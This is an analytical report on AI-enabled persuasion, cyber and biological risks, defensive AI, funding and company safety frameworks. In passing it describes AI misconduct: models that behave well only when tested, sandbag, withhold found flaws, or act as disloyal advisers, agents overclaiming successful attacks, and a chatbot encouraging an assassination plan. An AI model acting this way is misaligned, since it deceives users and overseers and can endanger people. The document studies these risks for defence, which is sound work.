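The distinction between disengagement and deradicalisation suggests targeting actions rather than beliefs. Someone who came to believe with a chatbot's help that AI systems deserve legal rights may be no danger to anyone, but a person who copies model weights for an AI is dangerous whatever they believe. Looking for actions such as secret payments or attempts to get round a security rule would intrude less on people's opinions. It would also avoid the error in Rudakubana's case, because an AI's recruits may share no ideology.

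### A recruiter that its maker can change

An AI company can retrain its model, which no government can do with a terrorist group's recruiters. The research group FAR.AI tests whether models will argue for harmful things. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), it instructed a model to argue for or against a statement and used a second model to judge whether each message tried to persuade the user. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini would try to win users over to mass violence in this test, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points.

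Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI's work, so it has an interest in the story. The test scored attempts to persuade, whether or not they worked, so it does not show that Gemini could have talked anyone into supporting violence. Still, it found a fault that Google could reduce for all its users at once. The fix would not apply to modified open models, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detected a test.

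Records of conversations are less useful if nobody reads them in time. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise". Armed police at the castle stopped him, and the messages later became evidence at his sentencing, where he received nine years.

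The chatbot encouraged a plan that Chail brought to it, so it did not recruit him in the full sense. He was mentally ill, and he had already tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. A system designed to recruit could do far more, including spending a year on one person before asking for anything.

Withdrawing a model can also meet resistance from the people who like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the protests, and many users preferred it for their work, but others described losing a friend. Exit programmes try to replace the companionship that people lose when they leave a movement. A developer could likewise warn users before retiring a model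 and direct them to human support, though it might have to withdraw a dangerous model first and help its users afterwards.

The greatest difference between human and AI recruiters is scale. In the example with 50 million users, the AI recruited one person in 100,000, or 500 people. At that success rate, a human recruiter who approached 100 people a year would need about 1,000 years to find one recruit. An AI could therefore recruit hundreds of people while being very poor at recruiting by human standards.

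That scale also makes better research possible. A trial would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard had halved a recruitment rate of one in 100,000. A large chatbot company could run a trial of that size, which Channel could never do. The company would still have to identify the recruits correctly, so a more practical trial would track something more common, such as users sending money or breaking a rule because the chatbot asked them to.

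## Whether defensive AI scales equally well on every route

Besides retraining their models, AI companies can use them for defence, and so can software makers and vaccine laboratories. Attackers will have more AI too, so much depends on which side gains more when both can use thousands of AI workers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies a general form of this problem. In its models of invasions and hacking, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the defender can eventually cover every way in.

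### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Their model of hacking starts with a program that contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a random selection of them. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable ones.

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a program with 10 flaws. When each finds 2, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 when each finds 8 and to zero when each finds all 10. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar tools, the defender does better.

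Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Full protection at any one point must stop almost every attack there. The defender must be able to protect every point fully if it spends enough. Until it has spent that much, there must be gaps that an attacker can use. Finally, an attack must fail overall if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at even one.

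Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors surrounding a ship would collide with one another. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors. Each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). Doubling both A and D doubles the expected hits, however large the defence already is.

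Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogens to future work. Five practical properties help to show whether a route is more like software or more like missile defence:

| Property | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses run out? | Perhaps, if repairs outpace new flaws | Possible pathogens do not, but they have few ways into the body | Probably not, because there is always another topic or argument |
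| Can defenders copy one fix to everyone? | Yes, as a software update | They can copy a vaccine's design, but must make every dose | They can copy a correction, but each person must read and believe it |
| Can they check that it worked? | Yes for a known flaw, by repeating the attack | Yes, through laboratory tests and trials | Only if they know the right answer |
| How long does deployment take? | Hours to years | Months to years | Seconds for people who already use the tool |
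| Must the protected person consent? | The machine's owner usually must | Yes for a vaccine, no for cleaner air in a public building | Yes, and they must keep listening |

Consent is a bigger obstacle for defenders than for attackers. A defender's AI generally needs a hospital's permission to repair its computers, even though a criminal's AI can break into them without it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

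From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest. The organisers planted the flaws used for scoring.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems in the August 2025 final together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's results page gives higher rates, 86% for finding flaws and 68% for repairing them, which match a total of 63 challenges, the count in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. On either count, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

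The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. They produced 11 repairs for the Java flaws and none for those in C, where memory flaws are common. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for work on important real software, and that the finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

### Early access to the strongest models

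Open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months. A developer can use that time to give defenders its strongest model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The programme started with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month.

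OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak and is putting $1 billion into subsidised access over six months for users such as local governments and community banks. In October 2026 its researchers used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the model found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The model wrote a working attack and a proposed repair for each, for about $1,280 per flaw.

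How many of the flaws get repaired depends heavily on who owns the code:

| Search | Flaws found | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser | 271 | 271 |
| OpenAI, testing a later model on Firefox | 81 serious ones | 81 |
| OpenAI, searching the Linux kernel | 948 | 61 when its ten-day study ended |
| Anthropic, searching open-source software up to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 possible, of which reviewers had confirmed 6,009 | 629 |

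Mozilla pays engineers to work on its own browser, but much of the software that Anthropic searched depends on volunteers, several of whom asked the company to slow down. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had repaired about 12% of them. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But when it gave its first results in May, it had expected many more repairs to follow soon.

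Critics think even these figures overstate the programme's success. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic won't release the details outsiders need to check its claims. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that, of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, 1,654 were duplicates, 419 had been withdrawn and only 217 were listed as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

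Slow repair changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which assumes that an attacker can't use a flaw once the defender has found it. Suppose each side finds 9 of a program's 10 flaws. The attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if the defender repairs all 9, but about 8 if the defender repairs only 12% of them. A better search tool won't help defenders much until they can repair what it finds.

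There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. By the end of OpenAI's study, people were already publicly discussing 299 of the 948 Linux flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, which many servers use for remote logins, has also seen researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified. This overlap helps defenders who repair flaws quickly, but it means attackers probably know about the flaws that slower defenders have yet to fix.

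It is too early to tell whether the flaws are running out. OpenAI's model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla had repaired 271, though some of the 81 may have been in new code. Hackaday reports that Microsoft repaired nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". But Google found that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers exploited was rising similarly.

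Defenders may not have to repair everything at once. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Defenders could start with those, but the list can't include flaws that attackers have used without anyone noticing, and AI is making it much cheaper to turn the rest into attacks.

### Vaccines, detection and protective equipment

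AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already fast in the last pandemic. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, and trials and production took most of that time. Volunteers' immune systems needed weeks to respond, and researchers then had to wait until enough people in the comparison group had caught the disease.

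AI could still save some time by picking designs that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping factories find production faults. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of the discovery of a new pandemic threat, partly by preparing for whole families of viruses in advance. Even that would be slow against a disease whose cases doubled every four days, because one case would become more than 30 million in 100 days if the disease spread unchecked.

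Earlier detection would help with this. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage, and AI can look for sequences that don't belong there. Noticing the same disease 12 days sooner would mean responding when there were one-eighth as many cases. But somebody still has to collect samples regularly and pay for the laboratory work, and a government has to act on the warning.

Protective equipment comes closest to meeting the first condition for defence to win in the long run. A good mask or air filter blocks airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry, so using AI to design a new pathogen does little to help an attacker get past it. But factories have to make the masks before people need them, and most of the cost is in materials and production, so a thousand more AI workers would give a defender few extra masks without more factories.

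Attackers also have to do the physical work of growing a pathogen and keeping it alive. More AI labour may therefore speed up both sides less than it does in hacking. The attackers' advantage is that they can prepare in secret and choose when to begin.

### Chatbots that weaken conspiracy beliefs, and chatbots that spread them

The best evidence that AI can correct false beliefs on a large scale comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe it and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true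 and one misleading.

A chatbot like this can respond to each person's own reasons, which a video shown to millions cannot do, and running another copy costs little. But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. People who distrust AI companies may never start such a conversation.

The same ability can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for or against it. Both the standard model and a version without its safeguards raised belief about as much as they lowered it. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory.

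Two other results in that study favour the defender. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. After it had persuaded someone of a false theory, a second conversation that corrected the claims could undo the effect.

### Whether truth gives the defender an advantage

The instruction to be accurate probably made a difference because there is less accurate evidence for a false conspiracy theory than against it. This gives defenders an advantage when a developer can enforce accuracy. But an attacker with its own model has no reason to accept the restriction, and in the British experiments inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

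Conspiracy theories are also an easy case, since fact-checkers can often agree on whether one is true. But a persuader can argue either side of whether a government should pay for another safety check without lying, because the answer depends partly on values and uncertain forecasts.

Truth may be a bigger advantage when people hear both sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Two AI systems that had read it argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. An official talking alone to an AI adviser hears no opposing argument and has no verified quotations. A ministry could provide both, at least for decisions where the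 relevant documents exist.

The missile-defence formula may describe persuasion better than the formula for software flaws. Suppose an attacker holds 1,000 conversations that would each mislead one person in 10, and a defender answers every one with a correction that works half the time. The attacker misleads 50 people. If both sides do ten times as much, it misleads 500. People have limited time to listen, so this growth has to stop somewhere, but it could stop with a great many people misled. (These numbers are illustrative, and a correction that nearly always worked would give a much better result.)

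### AI-written Community Notes

On X, users propose Community Notes and other users rate them, so no single authority decides what is true. Software estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's usual viewpoint and how much reflects the note itself. X then shows the notes that people who normally disagree with each other find helpful.

In July 2025 X began a trial that let AI systems write Community Notes, which human users still rate. AI can write a note within seconds of a post appearing, when it could do the most good. But the number of raters does not grow with the number of notes, so if there were ten times as many notes and each person rated no more than before, each note would get on average a tenth as many ratings. Maintainers of free software have the same problem with AI-written reports of flaws.

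X could let AI rate the notes too, but agreement between people with opposing views is the main reason to trust the system. Copies of one model playing the two sides would not be independent, and whoever controlled the model could decide which corrections appeared.

### When the adviser is also a persuader

In private conversations, which notes can't reach, a personal AI adviser of the kind Buterin recommends could point out missing facts or a conflict of interest. The success of corrective conversations suggests such an adviser could work. But it would have to be trusted and good at changing minds to protect its user, and a disloyal adviser could use those qualities against the user.

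Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of misleading someone who has no adviser. A loyal adviser would cut that to 4%, while a disloyal one would help the attacker and raise it to 60%. Having an adviser would reduce the overall danger only if the chance of it being disloyal was below about 29%. If a disloyal adviser could persuade its user of anything, that limit would fall to about 17%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why a more persuasive adviser has to meet a higher standard of trust.

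The average also doesn't reflect a risk to society as a whole. If millions of people use advisers built on one model and that model is disloyal, it could mislead all of them at once. Using several models would reduce this risk only if they didn't share the same fault. People may also choose bad advisers, given that participants liked the AI that promoted conspiracy theories better than the one that corrected those theories.

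An AI adviser would be easier to trust if it only showed the user the strongest evidence on the other side, with links to the original documents, and offered no conclusion of its own. It could still mislead by choosing what to show, but other people could check its sources and compare its choices with another model's.

Defenders in computer security also depend on models they have reason to fear. In August 2026 OpenAI paused any internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

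Defenders can at least test much of this work. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux project, AI agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Engineers can also check whether a proposed repair stops an attack. They can't easily check whether a model has withheld a flaw it found, so it would be sensible to search the same code with models from several companies.

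The companies also decide who gets the help. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests before OpenAI gave vetted users a more permissive one. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, an engineer, used his Daybreak access to find, in two hours, a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Justicz believes OpenAI has since made his level of access less useful. He also said he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join, so an attacker might get in too.

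### How far the evidence allows a ranking

Extra AI labour most clearly improves defence on the cyber route. Repairs are easy to test, and a company that controls its own software can send them to all its users. The gain is much smaller for software that volunteers maintain and for machines that nobody updates. Attackers may still benefit first, because AI currently finds flaws much faster than people repair them. Funding maintainers could shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage more than another tool for finding flaws would.

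It is unclear whether biology or persuasion ranks second in how well defensive AI scales. Some biological defences work against many pathogens, but they have to be manufactured and tested in trials, which limits how much AI can speed them up. Chatbots can spread across a country in a day, but they have been about as good at creating false beliefs as at correcting them. If a developer could prove that its AI adviser was loyal, and if people were willing to use it, defence against persuasion might grow faster than defence against pathogens. Without that proof, distributing more advisers could make people easier to mislead.

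## Where money and attention go, and whether measurability explains it

The cyber route, where extra AI labour most clearly helps defenders, also attracts by far the most money. Charities, governments and AI companies spend little specifically on defence against AI persuasion. They may be neglecting it because funders like measurable results, and a society's resistance to persuasion is hard to measure. They may also be responding sensibly to a smaller danger, or to defences that don't work well.

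### What each kind of payer spends

Funders rarely report their spending by route. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. One outside analysis sorted the organisations by field and estimated that $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The analysis had no category for persuasion, so the AI figure probably includes any money for work on it.

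Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is much larger. By one estimate, it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the total from the main funders, and could give $1 billion in 2026. The estimate combines all kinds of AI safety work.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may soon rival it. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and promised at least $1 billion for 2026, much of it for health. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, though WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the larger pledge has no time frame.

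The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas for its first resilience grants: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reports that these grants total more than $130 million, citing a post by Sam Altman. Persuasion is not one of the four, although the work on young people might cover attachment to chatbots. The foundation plans to add other areas later.

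Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with company and charitable money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. Judging by their titles and recipients, about four concern biology and three concern cybersecurity. None concerns persuasion, although the fund had also asked for proposals on synthetic content.

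Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has done the opposite. In the first half of 2026 it made five grants for work on advanced AI, worth about $1.16 million, and 60% of the money went to tests of manipulation. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000, both to help the EU's AI Office prepare to enforce its rules.

*Strengthening AI resilience*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists 20 research grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. Two concern false information. One studies AI-made disinformation during security incidents, and the other aims to build AI agents that check whether information is true. None of the 20 titles mentions biological weapons, so not every funder puts biology ahead of persuasion.

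The American government has cut its defences against foreign influence. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on the subject. In April the State Department closed an office that tracked foreign propaganda, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said had cost more than $50 million a year. The National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on misinformation the same month. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to a centre that pooled intelligence on foreign influence. The administration argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. None of these bodies worked mainly on AI, but their staff were well placed to notice a foreign campaign that used it.

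The European Commission moved in the other direction when it announced the European Democracy Shield in November 2025. The Shield supports a network of fact-checkers and includes a centre where governments can share warnings about foreign interference. It draws on several EU programmes and has no single budget.

Company spending is the hardest to compare. OpenAI values the subsidised access in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders at $1 billion, but that is the price of the service, not cash spent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Monitoring can catch a model manipulating people or hacking, so this overhead can't be assigned to defence against only one of them.

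| Kind of payer | Payer and period | Total | Cyber and biology | Persuasion | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34 million | $2.6 million for biology, cyber not separate | Not separate | Sorts whole organisations, not projects |
| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | About $400 million | Not separate | Not separate | An estimate for all AI safety work |
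| Philanthropy | OpenAI Foundation, first resilience grants, 2026 | Over $130 million | Two of four areas | Not an area | Total also covers model safety and young people |
| Philanthropy | Founders Pledge, first half of 2026 | $1.16 million | None | $700,000 | Pays for tests, not protection |
| Companies and philanthropy | AI Safety Fund, 11 projects | Over $5 million | About 7 projects | No project | Counts projects, not dollars |
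| Government | UK AI Security Institute, 20 grants | At most £4 million | A few on securing AI systems, none on biological weapons | 2 grants, at most £400,000 | Upper limits, not actual sums |
| Government | US State Department office, until 2025 | Over $50 million a year | None | All of it | Covered foreign propaganda of every kind |
| Company | OpenAI's Daybreak, six months | $1 billion | All cyber | None | Value of a service, not cash |

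Adding up the rows would count some money twice. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation gave the AI Safety Fund $1 million in 2024, and Tallinn has supported both that fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At most about $1.2 million, from Founders Pledge and the British government, is clearly for work on AI and persuasion. The true total is higher, because the larger funders don't report persuasion separately.

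Schools and news organisations may already protect people from persuasion, and their budgets are far larger. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits and makes community journalism one of its three priorities. The European Commission has proposed about €8.6 billion for culture, media and civil society from 2028 to 2034. In July 2025, however, the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had set aside for two years of public broadcasting.

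American public schools spend roughly $900 billion a year. If one thousandth of that went to teaching pupils to judge sources, the resulting $900 million would exceed all the philanthropic sums in the table combined. Spending like this should be counted separately because nobody knows how much it helps against AI. For example, a local newspaper might expose a minister who has handed too much authority to an AI adviser, but it might also have no reporter covering the ministry.

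### How company rules treat manipulation

AI companies also divide their attention through safety frameworks, which state the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counts twelve developers with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to Founders Pledge, Google is the only major developer that formally tracks manipulation as a capability.

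OpenAI used to track the risk of AI persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, set risk levels for persuasion, as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and AI autonomy. A model would have reached the top level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

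1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify how the capability would cause severe harm.
2. It is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It is new, in that nobody could have done the same thing as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021.
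5. Its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and setting rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an October 2026 revision made human agency one of the Model Spec's five core values, but that OpenAI admitted its current models did not fully follow the new version.

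Critics objected to the removal. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but argued that OpenAI should still track it. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) sided with OpenAI and thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical or biological weapon.

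Google added a threshold for manipulation five months later, which it calls exploratory. A model would reach it if people could misuse the model to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In April 2026 Google raised the security it recommends for the weights of such models, to help protect against disloyal employees and well-resourced criminals. It recommends the same level for models that pass its cyber and weapons thresholds. It recommends nothing stricter for manipulation because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

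The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation alongside three other risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, such as ministers. For each of the four risks, a company has to write scenarios, test its model and decide in advance how much risk it will accept.

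The code has already changed what companies write down. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, named harmful manipulation as one of four risks. A developer's framework reproduced by METR (2025) lists the same four. But OpenAI defined three tiers of danger for each of the other three risks and none for manipulation. It described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The code generally calls for measurable tiers, so the AI Office could reasonably ask why manipulation has none.

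| Document | Cyber and weapons | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Four risk levels each | Four risk levels |
| OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Two thresholds each | Excluded |
| Google's framework, September 2025 | One threshold each | One exploratory threshold |
| Google's framework, April 2026 | Adds a lower threshold for weapons, none for cyber | Keeps the exploratory threshold |
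| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers each | Named, with no tiers |

These rules may soon change again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main framework after its models' hacking abilities came close to the limits it had set. The rewrite would be a natural time to restore persuasion to the framework, but the pressure for it came from hacking.

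### The streetlight effect

The *streetlight effect* means working where results are easy to measure instead of where the problem lies. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how rewards can shift effort toward measurable work. In their paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can pay only for results it can measure. The employee therefore moves effort from the unmeasured tasks to the paid ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

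Suppose a safety team works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how it divides them between security flaws and persuasion. Let the protection from each task equal the square root of the hours spent on it, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. Twenty hours on each task give 8.9 units of protection in total. If the company then pays a bonus for every flaw repaired and nothing for work on persuasion, the team will put all 40 hours into flaws and produce only 6.3 units. Even if the bonus made the team work harder, it would need 80 hours a week on flaws to get back to 8.9. (These numbers are illustrative.)

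Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the bonus should be. When the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus for the first is a positive factor multiplied by

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task's cost rises as the employee does more of it. The bonus should therefore be smaller when the unmeasured task is valuable and when the two tasks compete for the same time. In the safety team's case, an extra hour costs the same on either task, so C₁₂ equals C₂₂. If B₁ also equals B₂, the best bonus is zero.

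Paying a fixed salary is one remedy. Another is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a bonus for the first does not draw effort from the second. For a funder, this would mean having a separate budget and staff for defense against persuasion, so that those projects did not compete with ones that can report how many flaws they repaired.

The theory fits an AI company or a government office fairly well. A team that helped Mozilla repair 271 flaws in Firefox can report that number to its managers, but a team might have nothing to count after stopping a ministry from depending on one AI adviser. The theory fits a donor like Tallinn less well, since he does not have to justify his giving to an employer. But the organisations that apply for his money may still propose projects with clear results because they expect those to have a better chance of being funded.

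There are signs of the effect in practice. Measurability is one of OpenAI's five criteria. The OpenAI Foundation chose its first areas partly for their immediate impact, which favours work that shows results soon. Google seems to have become better at measuring AI manipulation before it set a threshold for it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold built on the company's research into how AI manipulation works and how to evaluate it.

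However, researchers can already measure some aspects of persuasion well. The British experiments measured how far AI moved the opinions of tens of thousands of people, and Google's tests compare participants who have AI with a group that doesn't. It is much harder to show that a change in opinion would lead to a disaster, or that a defence would prevent one.

OpenAI's framework also contains strong evidence that measurability isn't the whole explanation. It has a second list, called research categories, for dangers that the company can't yet measure rigorously or that don't meet its criteria for other reasons. The list includes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says it can't fully study without classified information. Persuasion isn't on this list either, though OpenAI could have put it there if measurement had been the only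 problem.

OpenAI's framework still covers some persuasion under another name. One research category, for models that carry out long attacks without human direction, includes deceiving people to get into computer systems. That category deals with persuasion as a step in an attack on a guarded system, and would not cover an AI adviser that gains power through lawful decisions.

### Other explanations for the small budget

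Persuasion may get less money because funders expect it to do less harm. Its effects fade, and AI has had no visible influence on elections. Funders who look for mass casualties would also tend to overlook a gradual loss of authority to an AI adviser, which could be catastrophic without killing thousands of people at once. If low expected harm is the reason, funders who think persuasion is very dangerous should fund work on it, and those who don't should reject even projects with excellent measurements. Founders Pledge fits the first half of this prediction because it considers manipulation a serious future risk and funds tests of it.

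Another explanation is that funders see few good remedies. Labels barely weaken an argument, and prebunking may only teach people to recognise a trick when a researcher asks them to. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which roughly halved the effect of AI persuasion in their short trials, offers a good way to test this explanation. If it is right, some funders should now be willing to pay for a larger trial that lasts months. If none will, a shortage of remedies probably wasn't holding them back.

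Political opposition is easier to see in the record. People who work on misinformation can be accused of policing opinions, while few people object to repairing software. In 2025 the American government cut its programmes against misinformation while European governments expanded theirs. Both had access to the same research, so new evidence about what works cannot explain both decisions. Politics probably explains much of the difference, although European governments also had more reason to fear Russian interference close to home.

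A fourth possibility is that funders leave persuasion to schools, newspapers and public broadcasters. But others also spend heavily on cybersecurity, and the OpenAI Foundation still chose it as a priority. The research company Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. Spending by others can therefore explain the gap only if funders think schools and newspapers do their part better than companies protect their own computers.

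An experiment could separate these explanations better than the public record can. Researchers could ask grantmakers to score hypothetical proposals, randomly varying whether each addresses persuasion or attacks through chokepoints, the expected harm, the evidence that the remedy works, the quality of the measurements and the risk of political controversy. If persuasion proposals scored lower with every other feature equal, something else about the subject would be deterring funders. If good measurements raised scores much more than evidence of effectiveness did, the streetlight effect would be a convincing explanation.

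The main AI safety funders employ only about 110 people on this work, so the study would need to recruit most of them or include government grant officers. If 100 people each rated 20 proposals, the resulting 2,000 ratings would, in ideal conditions, give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one-eighth of a standard deviation between two versions of a proposal. The study would also have to hide its purpose, because grantmakers who knew it was about bias could correct for their own.

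Until someone runs such a study, the evidence supports different explanations for different funders. Politics best fits the American cuts. Measurement difficulties fit the missing tiers in company rules, but OpenAI's belief that society should provide the remedy seems to matter at least as much. The philanthropic figures are too vague to favour any explanation.

### What the next dollar would buy

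Funders neglect a route if the next dollar spent on it would reduce expected harm more than the next dollar spent elsewhere would, so a route's share of spending does not show whether it is neglected.

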